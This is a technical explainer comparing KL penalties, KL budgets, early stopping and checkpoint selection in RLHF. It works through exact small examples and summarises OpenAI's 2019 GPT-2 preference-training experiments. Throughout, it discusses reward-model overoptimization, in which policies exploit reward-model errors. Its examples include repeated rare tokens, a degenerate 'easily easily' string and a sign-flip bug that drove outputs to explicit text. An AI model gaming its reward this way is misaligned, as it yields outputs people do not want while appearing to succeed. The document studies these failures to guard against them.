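# Early stopping, KL budgets and checkpoint selection as alternatives to a KL penalty

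## What a KL penalty, a KL budget and early stopping each do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model already fine-tuned on example answers. Developers collect people's comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a second model to predict which response people prefer, and train the language model to score well on those predictions. The predictions are imperfect, so with enough training the language model drifts toward responses that score highly but that people do not like. A KL penalty, a KL budget and early stopping are ways to limit this drift. A KL penalty lowers the model's score in proportion to its distance from the starting model, a KL budget sets a maximum distance, and early stopping ends training before the drift goes too far.

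### Fitting a reward model and training against it

The model that predicts people's preferences is the reward model. It is usually a language model with one extra output, a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and choose one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way to turn those choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

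P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. If two responses score 3 and 1, the model predicts that people choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. The loss on that pair is 0.13 if the annotator chose that response and 2.13 if the annotator chose the other, in which case fitting moves the two scores closer together. Adding 10 to every score would not change the prediction or the losses, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own, and nobody can tell from the reward level alone whether a policy has trained for long enough.

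The policy, π, is the language model being trained, which gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model that training starts from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for moving π toward higher reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it samples from the policy and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better samples more probable.

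One PPO update on a language model goes as follows. The policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A learned value function supplies the score that one would have expected, and the difference between actual and expected is the advantage, A. The optimizer then takes several gradient steps on the same batch, raising the probability of tokens (words or word fragments) with positive advantage and lowering the probability of tokens with negative advantage. Those steps reuse old samples, and the samples become a worse guide as the policy moves away from the version that generated them. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ of each token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and maximizes

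min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

with ε at, say, 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling, making it more probable still earns nothing, and its gradient is zero. Then comes a fresh batch, and every ratio starts again at 1.

The reward model's score is the proxy reward. It stands in for the gold reward, which is human judgment or, in synthetic experiments, the score of a larger reward model used in place of a human. Training moves the policy toward the outputs the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates most. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens whose repetition raises the score because of an artefact of the reward model's training. Early in a run, gains in proxy reward mostly bring gains in gold reward. Later, the reward model's errors make up more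 of each gain, until gold reward peaks and then falls while proxy reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimization.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so testing on held-out examples reveals overfitting. An overoptimized policy can still do well on new prompts when the same reward model scores them. The usual early stopping rule in machine learning, to stop when the loss on held-out data starts to rise, therefore does not carry over directly.

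### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

Penalties and budgets need a measure of how far the policy has moved. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of a log-ratio of probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over y drawn from π, of ln( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B, so the KL divergence is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them gives 0.511. A policy identical to the reference has a KL of zero, and a policy that always answers A has a KL of ln 2, or 0.693, the maximum in this example.

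A real language model has too many possible responses to compute the average exactly, so practitioners sample responses from the policy, compute each one's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it can even be negative, which the true KL never is. In the two-response example, a batch of ten samples from the policy contains one B on average, but about 7% of batches contain three or more, and with exactly three the estimate is −0.07.

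*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares the plain log-ratio, K1, with K3, which is q − 1 − ln q, where q is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. K3 is never negative and has the same average as K1. In the example, it is 0.143 for A and 2.391 for B, and its average under the policy is again 0.368. People often prefer K3 for its lower variance, although the two estimators are about equally noisy when the policy and reference are as far apart as they are here. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the average of K2, half the squared log-ratio, generally does not equal the KL. In the example, it is 0.285.

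A rule that stops training at a set KL uses only the value of the KL estimate. A penalty also needs the right gradient, and an estimator with a correct value can still have a wrong gradient. Differentiating K1 as a term in the training loss gives an expected gradient of zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference policy. Subtracting K1 from the reward instead gives the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training was stable with K1 in the reward, became unstable at several values of β (the penalty's coefficient) with K1 in the loss, and collapsed with K3 in the reward. K3 in the loss, which is how the popular PPO variant GRPO applies its penalty, has a biased gradient but trained stably. The reward in these runs was an automatic check of the answer, so they are evidence about whether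 the penalty works as written and have little to do with overoptimization. Because the estimator and its placement affect the penalty this much, two papers that both report β = 0.1 may have applied quite different penalties.

KL can be measured per token or per response, and the two are easy to confuse. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Lambert's sample code sums over the response in one place and averages over tokens in another. A drift of 0.02 nats per token is 4 nats for a response of 200 tokens and 20 nats for one of 1,000. A typical response is about 55 times as probable under the policy as under the reference at 4 nats, and nearly half a billion times as probable at 20. A fixed limit per token also allows more drift per response if responses grow longer during training.

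### The three procedures

In symbols, with E[r] for the average proxy reward of the policy's responses and KL for the divergence from the reference policy:

| Procedure | Objective | What the practitioner chooses | What the practitioner monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Maximize E[r] − β·KL | β, and the length of the run | Proxy reward, and the KL that results |
| KL budget | Maximize E[r] subject to KL ≤ δ | δ, and a way to enforce it | KL, against δ |
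| Early stopping | Maximize E[r]; halt when a condition holds | The quantity to watch, its threshold, how often to check | That quantity |

A KL penalty subtracts β from the objective for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy, so the final KL depends on how much reward the policy can gain by diverging. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, because if every score is multiplied by ten, the same β restrains the policy a tenth as much. The exact optimum of the penalized objective is the tilted policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β) and normalized. Training approaches this optimum gradually, so a penalized run that ends before reaching it is also, to some extent, an early-stopped run.

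With a KL budget, the practitioner sets a limit δ on the KL and lets the penalty coefficient β vary. Because δ is in nats, its meaning doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Schulman and colleagues use a constraint because it is hard to find one β that performs well across different problems, or even within one problem whose characteristics change during learning, though their constraint applies to single updates. A practitioner can enforce the budget by solving the constrained problem directly, by raising and lowering β during training to hold the KL near a target (an adaptive KL controller), or by training on reward alone and stopping when the KL reaches δ.

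Stopping a run at a KL limit keeps the policy within that limit, but it returns whichever policy the optimizer had when it reached the limit, while the constrained objective defines the best policy within it. The learning rate and batch size can affect the optimizer's path, and neither appears in the formula for the penalty or the budget.

Early stopping does not have to use KL. A run can stop after a set number of steps, at a chosen level of proxy reward, or when some held-out score falls. With checkpoint selection, the practitioner saves the policy at intervals, lets the run continue past any plausible stopping point, and then chooses among the saved versions. This uses more compute, but the practitioner sees the whole training curve before choosing.

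### KL from the reference and KL from the previous update

PPO already limits how far a policy moves in each update, and the KL reported by a PPO program is often the distance from the policy one update earlier, not from the reference policy. Every KL in the 2017 PPO paper is of this kind, and the paper has no reference policy. Its alternative to clipping is a penalty on the KL between the old policy and the new one. The penalty's coefficient doubles when an update's KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves when it is less than the target divided by 1.5. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82 at its best setting, the adaptive penalty 0.74 and a fixed penalty 0.72. With no limit, the average was −0.39. These results are evidence that large single updates wreck training, but not evidence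 about overoptimization, because a simulated robot's reward does not stand in for a human judge.

A policy can move far from the reference through a series of small updates. Suppose the policy in the two-response example raises its probability of response A from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight steps of five percentage points. Each step takes it at most 0.011 nats from the previous policy, and the eight steps sum to about 0.05 nats, but the final policy is 0.368 nats from the reference.

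The phrase "early stopping" has the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of teaching documentation with code, describes an implementation that stops taking gradient steps when the average KL from the old policy passes a threshold, by default 0.01. This ends only the current update, which could otherwise run to 80 gradient steps. The program then collects new data and continues, so a default run of 50 updates can stop early in every update. Lambert's sample code for PPO on language models likewise logs "approx_kl", which compares the policy with the version that generated the batch, uses half the squared log-ratio, and averages over tokens. Using that number for a KL budget would mean measuring from the wrong policy, with a different estimator and in different units.

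Lambert calls the combination of the two limits double regularization, and observes that language-model training often takes only one gradient step per batch. In that case the clipping never acts, and a penalty on distance from the reference policy restrains the policy instead. Some training runs take more steps, though. Tülu 3, a family of open models, was trained with four update iterations per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one at 405 billion.

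Penalized and early-stopped runs can be compared by their KL distance from the reference policy. They may reach different policies, or the same ones through different settings. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though it may require more training steps. If so, a penalty reduces overoptimization more than stopping at the same distance does. He cites no experiment for this claim, but OpenAI's 2022 experiments are directly relevant to it. Practitioners also need a way to choose when to stop, because only gold reward shows the peak, and it is normally too expensive to measure throughout a run.

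## An exact three-response example: when stopping and penalizing give the same policy

With only three possible responses, we can compare stopping and penalizing exactly. Suppose that for one prompt the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.80, B 0.19 and C 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. A is the usual answer, B is a better one, and C is a rare response that may be excellent or may be overrated by the reward model. The average proxy reward starts at 0.21 and would reach 2 if the policy always answered C.

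### The optimum under a KL penalty

The penalized objective for a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

and the tilted policy is

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms of the second formula gives r(y) = β·ln(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β)

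Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The tilted policy is therefore the single best policy under the penalty.

At β = 0.5, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1 for A, 7.39 for B and 54.6 for C. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.800, 1.404 and 0.546, and dividing each by their sum, 2.750, gives the policy.

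| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.800 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.275 | 0.024 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.371 | 0.053 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.511 | 0.199 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.253 | 0.727 | 3.12 | 1.71 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reads this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the tilted policy is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 80, the evidence at β = 0.5 favours C by a factor of 54.6, and the posterior odds are 0.68 to 1. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, which is C. The paper points out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model, so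 the loss of variety is a separate problem from overoptimization. On this reading, the penalty gives training a target distribution to approximate. An unpenalized run's only target is always answering C, and the policy it produces when stopped early depends on the path training took.

### The same optimum from a KL budget

With a budget, the problem is to maximize the average reward subject to KL ≤ δ. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches one multiplier, β, to the KL limit and another, μ, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

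L = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·[KL(π ‖ π_ref) − δ] − μ·[Σ π(y) − 1]

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β·ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β − μ = 0

and therefore π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(−1 − μ/β). The last factor is the same for every response and only makes the probabilities sum to 1, so this is the tilted policy again. What remains is to find the β at which the KL equals δ. The KL of the tilted policy falls steadily as β rises, so each binding budget has exactly one matching β, and a budget of 0.80 nats matches β = 0.5. The average reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL is convex, so there is no other local maximum to worry about. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) reaches the tilted policy by the same route, but there β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β used here.

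Every policy with a KL of 0.80 has the same penalty as the tilted policy. Since the tilted policy has the highest penalized score, it must also have the highest proxy reward of any policy at that KL. By the formula for J, any other policy at that KL has a proxy reward lower by β·KL(π ‖ π_β). The tilted policies for all values of β therefore trace the KL–reward frontier for proxy reward, and the slope at each point is β. At β = 0.5, raising the KL budget by 0.01 nats raises the highest achievable proxy reward by about 0.005.

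Reward in RLHF runs has grown roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, which Korbak and colleagues say their Bayesian account does not yet explain. The tilted policies on the frontier follow the same relation when β is large enough to keep them close to the reference policy. Their gain in reward is approximately σ·√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy, and the formula is exact when the rewards follow a normal distribution. In the three-response example, the formula gives a gain of 0.105 at β = 2, where the true gain is 0.112, and a gain of 0.55 at β = 0.5, where the true gain is 0.70.

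Best-of-N sampling trades KL for reward without training. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N comes close to the constrained optimum for long sequences when N grows exponentially with their length. The gap is larger for a single choice among three responses, where best-of-7 has a KL of 0.81 and a proxy reward of 0.86, while the tilted policy at the same KL has a proxy reward of 0.91.

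### Natural gradient: stopping at time t equals a penalty of 1/t

Whether an unpenalized run passes through the tilted policies depends on how it updates the policy. Suppose that the policy is a table with one adjustable number, a logit θ(y), for each response, and that π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). The ordinary gradient of the average reward with respect to θ(y) is

π(y)·(r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. The natural policy gradient multiplies this gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters changes the distribution. For a table, the factor π(y) cancels and each logit moves in proportion to r(y) − r̄.

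*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the resulting update. Each step of size η multiplies the probability of a response by exp(η·(r(y) − r̄)) and then normalizes, which is the multiplicative weights rule from online learning. Because r̄ is the same for every response, normalizing removes it. After k steps, with t = kη,

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(t·r(y))

This is the tilted policy with β = 1/t. With η = 0.1, stopping an unpenalized run after 10 steps gives the policy for β = 1, and stopping after 20 steps gives the policy for β = 0.5.

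*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) notes that each natural-gradient step maximizes reward minus a KL penalty measured from the current policy, with a coefficient of 1/η. In the example, 20 of these steps with a coefficient of 10 produce the same policy as one maximization with a coefficient of 0.5 and the penalty measured from the reference policy.

Adding an explicit penalty does not change the path either. With small steps, a penalized natural-gradient run at time t has reached the tilted policy for which

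1/β_effective = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β

so it passes through the same policies as the unpenalized run, more slowly, and comes to rest at β. With β = 0.5 and t = 2, it has got as far as the tilted policy for β = 0.79, at 0.26 nats. A plot of reward against KL could not distinguish the two runs.

The result also holds when a language model chooses one token at a time instead of a whole response. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same multiplicative update for tasks with many steps, with the expected final reward after a choice in place of r(y). Suppose the table has an entry for every token after every possible beginning of a response. The expected reward after an early token changes as training improves the later choices. Added up over the run, it equals the logarithm of the average of exp(t·r) over the reference policy's continuations from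 that token. The tilted policy reweights the token by exactly this average, so with small steps the whole response again follows the tilted distribution.

### Ordinary gradient takes another path

The ordinary gradient keeps the factor π(y), and this changes which response gains first. At the start of training, the natural gradient moves the logits of A, B and C at rates of −0.21, 0.79 and 1.79, while the ordinary gradient moves them at −0.168, 0.150 and 0.018. C's logit therefore rises more than twice as fast as B's under the natural gradient, but only about an eighth as fast under the ordinary gradient.

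If we integrate the ordinary gradient in small steps, C's probability rises from 1% to about 1.4%, then falls as B gains probability. When the KL reaches 0.80, the policy is very different from the tilted policy at the same KL. The table gives the gold reward for two cases, one where C is an exploit that people would rate at −2 and one where C really is worth 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold if C is worth −2 | Gold if C is worth 2 |
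|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.511 | 0.199 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary gradient, stopped | 0.215 | 0.772 | 0.013 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.210 | 0.722 | 0.068 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The rule β = 1/t also fails here. The ordinary-gradient run reaches 0.80 nats at about t = 6.4, and the tilted policy for β = 1/6.4 would answer C 97% of the time.

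If the ordinary-gradient run continues, C falls to about 0.6% as B passes 98%, and the proxy reward stays near 1, half the maximum. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that exact ordinary gradient ascent with small enough steps eventually reaches the best response, so C does take over, but only after a long plateau. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the starting probabilities matter, using three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converges quickly to the best action from starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but much more slowly from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, where the second-best action starts out more likely than the best.

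With the ordinary gradient, a penalized run starts in the same direction as an unpenalized one, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the reference policy, but it ends at a different policy. A KL penalty is equivalent to adding β·ln π_ref(y) to each reward and a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. Mei and colleagues prove that, for a tabular policy with exact gradients, ordinary gradient ascent with an entropy bonus converges exponentially fast to the optimum of the regularized objective. Without the bonus, the gap in reward shrinks only as 1/t. Given enough time, a penalized run with β = 0.5 therefore reaches the tilted policy, which has a proxy reward of 0.91, compared with 0.80 for an unpenalized run stopped at the same KL. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments on language models, penalized runs also had higher proxy reward at equal KL.

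### Higher proxy reward is not higher gold reward

The derivation shows only that the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference policy. If C is an exploit, the stopped ordinary-gradient policy has nearly seven times the gold reward of the tilted policy, because it still rarely produces C. If C is as good as its proxy score, the tilted policy has the higher gold reward. Neither result shows that stopping or penalizing is better in general. An exploit that the reference policy already produces often would also gain probability quickly under the ordinary gradient.

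High scores on rare responses may be unreliable, though. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, minimizing the loss without a limit on the scores pushes the third response's score infinitely far above the first's, and a policy trained on those scores converges to the third response, whose true reward is 0. If annotators compared 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy in the A, B, C example, only about 20 pairs would include C, so the reward model would have the least data on the response that the natural gradient favours most.

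Zhu and colleagues also write the KL and the gold reward of the tilted policy as functions of the penalty strength β, so one can compute how gold reward rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. With C worth −2, gold reward starts at 0.17, peaks at 0.27 when β is about 0.89 and the KL is about 0.20 nats, and drops to 0.11 at 0.80 nats. At β = 0.25 it is −1.20. Proxy reward rises throughout. This is a simple case of overoptimization, and it occurs even though every policy is the exact optimum of its penalized objective.

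### Multiplying the reward by ten

Suppose the reward model scores the responses 0, 10 and 20, which preserves their ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps. With β = 0.5, the penalized policy now answers C all but about 4 times in 100 million, and its KL rises from 0.80 to 4.61 nats. The optimal policy for a KL budget of 0.80 nats is unchanged, and only the multiplier changes, from 0.5 to 5.

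Stopping at a KL limit also has this advantage. A natural-gradient run with η = 0.1 reaches the same policy in 2 steps instead of the 20 it took before, and in the small-step limit an ordinary-gradient run follows the same path ten times as fast. Stopping after a fixed number of steps lacks this advantage, because the run would go ten times as far along its path.

The scale of a reward model's scores can depend on how long developers train it. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, further training on the single comparison keeps widening the gap between the two scores. A β that suited one reward model may therefore be far too weak for another trained longer on the same data.

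### Where the equivalence fails for neural networks

The derivations above choose the probabilities directly, and the problem is concave in them. Training changes parameters instead, and Mei and colleagues show that the average reward can be non-concave in the logits even for a table with a single prompt. A table of logits can still represent every policy, and *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) relies on this to prove that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same value. Korbak and colleagues note, however, that a neural network may be unable to represent the tilted policy.

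A budget can select a policy that no penalty selects. Suppose a network can reach only three policies: the reference policy with reward 0, one at a KL of 1 nat from the reference with reward 0.3, and one at 2 nats with reward 1. A budget of 1 nat selects the policy with reward 0.3. A penalty selects the policy at 2 nats if β is below 0.5 and the reference policy if β is above 0.5, but never the policy at 1 nat.

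Developers also don't usually train language models with the exact natural gradient, because the Fisher matrix for billions of parameters is too large to invert. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO that limits the KL of each update, is closely related to the natural gradient when steps are small. PPO takes clipped steps on sampled responses, so a response that is never sampled contributes nothing to an update, however high its score would have been. For rare responses, a real run may therefore resemble the ordinary-gradient example more than the natural-gradient one. However, a network also changes the probabilities of responses it has not sampled, which a table cannot do.

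A penalized run also has to converge before the tilted policy describes it, and a flat reward curve is weak evidence that it has. Mei and colleagues give an unpenalized example with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, in which the best response has probability 2ε. The policy's expected reward is more than half a point below the best reward, but the length of the gradient is at most 3ε. With ε = 0.001, that limit is 0.003, so training would look finished.

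Practitioners average the KL over prompts, so a KL budget doesn't limit each prompt separately. Suppose half of the prompts are like the example, and in the other half all responses score the same, so changing the policy there gains nothing. An average budget of 0.80 nats then allows 1.6 nats on the first half, where the optimal policy answers C 38% of the time. A penalty with one β for all prompts produces the same uneven allocation, and so does stopping a tabular natural-gradient run at that average. Limiting each prompt to 0.80 nats would require a different β for each prompt.

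Some recent methods vary the KL coefficient β. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets β by the difficulty of the problem and relaxes it where the model stays uncertain for several tokens in a row. In a 7-billion-parameter image-and-text reasoning model, adding this variable penalty raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% with standard GRPO to 54.7%. The gain suggests that a uniform penalty can be wasteful. Because training rewarded correct answers rather than a learned reward model's scores, the result doesn't test whether a variable penalty protects against errors in such a model.

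A budget may be too large to bind. In the example, a policy that always answers C has a KL of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, so any larger budget has the same optimum as no budget. A smaller budget can also fail to bind for much of a run because of the path the run takes. The ordinary-gradient run stays for a while near the policy that always answers B, which has a KL of 1.66 nats. A rule to stop at 2 nats would not end the run until C began to take over.

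### Early stopping and the L2 penalty in linear regression

The idea that early stopping acts like a penalty is much older than RLHF. Ridge regression keeps the coefficients of a linear model small by adding an L2 penalty, λ times the sum of their squares. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early also keeps them small. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares the two methods in the limit of small steps, with λ = 1/t, where t is the training time. The natural-gradient case follows the same rule, β = 1/t, but in regression the match is only approximate.

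Along a direction in which the data has variance s, ridge regression fits a fraction s/(s + λ) of what unpenalized least squares would fit, and gradient descent stopped at time t fits a fraction 1 − exp(−ts). With λ = 1/t and ts = 1, the fractions are 0.50 and 0.63. A different λ could make them equal for that s, but they would then differ for others. Ali and colleagues note that no formula for λ in terms of t makes them equal for every s.

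Even so, the consequences are small. The expected squared error of the stopped coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression at λ = 1/t. With the best t and the best λ, and averaged over a symmetric prior on the true coefficients, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. Ali and colleagues also prove that the stopped coefficients exactly solve a problem with a different quadratic penalty, whose weight along each direction is s/(exp(ts) − 1) instead of ridge's λ. This weight is close to 1/t in directions where the data have little variance and much smaller where they have a lot.

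These bounds concern random noise in data that both methods fit, so they do not carry over to a policy trained on a faulty reward model. In the A, B, C example, the ratio of gold rewards at equal KL is nearly 7 when C has a gold reward of −2. If C were bad enough, the tilted policy's gold reward could be negative while the stopped policy's stayed positive.

### The objection that a stopping rule supplies no gradient

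No gradient passes through a stopping rule, so it only decides how far training goes along an existing path, whereas a penalty in the objective also shapes the updates. For KL and the tabular natural gradient, this difference doesn't undermine the comparison, because every update already contains a KL penalty and the path consists of the penalized optima. It does matter with the ordinary gradient, because adding a penalty changes the path.

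The objection matters more when the criterion is a second reward model. Suppose that C is an exploit and the second model scores A, B and C correctly, at 0, 1 and −2. Training on the first model with the natural gradient and stopping when the second model's score peaks gives a gold reward of 0.27. Training on the average of the two models' scores, with β = 0.5, gives 0.63, because the average score of C is 0 and the policy shifts towards B. But training on the average also lets the policy exploit the second model's mistakes. Add a response D with a reference probability of 0.001, which the first model scores 0 and the second wrongly scores 10. Training on the average would now make the policy answer D about 90% of the time, whereas D's probability never rises above 0.001 if the second model is used only to choose when to stop.

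## OpenAI's 2019 experiments: adjusting the penalty to hold a KL target

With a fixed β, nobody knows in advance what KL a run will reach. In the three-response example, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the KL of the optimal policy from 0.80 to 3.12 nats, and a run that ends before it converges may stop well short of either figure. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues met this problem at OpenAI when they trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on human comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they chose a target KL first and adjusted β during the run to hold the KL there.

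### The tasks and the penalized reward

The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and four tasks. In two tasks, the model continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens. Labelers picked the happiest continuation in one and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two tasks, the model summarized Reddit posts or news articles in up to 75 tokens. Labelers chose the best of four outputs at a time. The team fitted a reward model to those choices and rescaled it to give its scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs. This rescaling means a given β has roughly the same effect with different reward models.

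PPO then maximized the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty in the reward itself, which gives the correct gradient. They used it to keep the outputs varied, as an entropy bonus would, and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable. In the continuation tasks, where labelers judged only style, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

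Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. A given reward function and β have only one optimal policy, the tilted policy, so some of the runs must not have reached their optimum, unless their reward models also differed.

For the continuation tasks, the team adjusted β to hold a KL target of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, or about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token. For the summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. When the continuation models were trained with 5,000 human comparisons per task, labelers preferred their continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. These evaluations varied the amount of human feedback but not the KL target, so they don't show whether 6 or 10 nats was a good choice.

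### One update of the controller

The controller compares the measured KL with the target, limits the relative error to 20% in either direction, and changes β by a tenth of the result:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats and the latest batch averages 10. The relative error is 2/8, or 0.25, which the clip reduces to 0.2. β rises by a tenth of that, or 2%. A batch at 40 nats would also raise it by 2%. At 8.4 nats the error is 0.05, so β rises by 0.5%. β falls when the KL is below the target, also by at most 2% per update.

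Even at the maximum rate of 2% per update, β takes 35 updates to double and grows about sevenfold in 100 (1.02¹⁰⁰ = 7.2). The continuation runs used 2 million samples in batches of 1,024, so at one update per batch, 100 updates take about 5% of a run. By contrast, the adaptive penalty in the 2017 PPO paper could double or halve its coefficient after a single update. A single noisy KL estimate has little effect on β under the 2019 rule, but β can also stay wrong for a long time.

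### How close the runs came to the frontier

To test the method against a known standard, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that a text was positive, and the policy was a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Policies trained with a reward model fitted to between 20,000 and 60,000 simulated comparisons scored nearly as high on the classifier as policies trained on the classifier directly. These runs used a KL target of 8 nats and five seeds per setting.

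Because OpenAI's researchers knew the reward function, they could also estimate the KL–reward frontier without training. They drew many continuations from the reference policy, weighted each by exp(r/β) to approximate the tilted policy, and computed the average reward and KL of the weighted sample. This method works only at modest KL because the number of samples required grows roughly as exp(KL), from about 3,000 per prompt at 8 nats to about half a billion at 20 nats.

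After 2 million samples, the number used in the main experiments, the PPO policies had clearly less reward than the frontier at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. A policy can therefore reach its KL target and still have much less reward than the best policy at that KL. The formula for the tilted policy describes these runs only after much more training than the main experiments used. The frontier in this test also measures only proxy reward. In a separate comparison, labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the one trained on the review classifier in 77% of contexts.

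### Training with no penalty, and with a sign error

Without the penalty, the policy produced almost the same string for every excerpt, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its average score was about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment under the classifier. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the text more varied, but it was still gibberish and scored just as well. Unlike a KL penalty, the entropy bonus did not use the reference policy's probabilities.

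An accident also showed the limits of the penalty. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it flipped the sign of the KL penalty too, so the model was still regularized toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not prevent the reward from pushing the model toward the content labelers rated lowest. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would let any labeler halt a run, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. This would be early stopping based on human judgment, without a preset threshold.

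### Holding the policy at a target and halting it there

The controller uses a penalty to enforce a KL budget. The practitioner chooses a target in nats, but the controller can change only the penalty coefficient β, which affects the KL with a delay, so the policy can go past the target.

In the three-response example, the target is 0.80 nats and the run starts at β = 0.5, the right value for that target. Each update takes one natural-gradient step of size 0.1 on the penalized objective and then adjusts β by the 2019 rule.

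| Update | β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward if C is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
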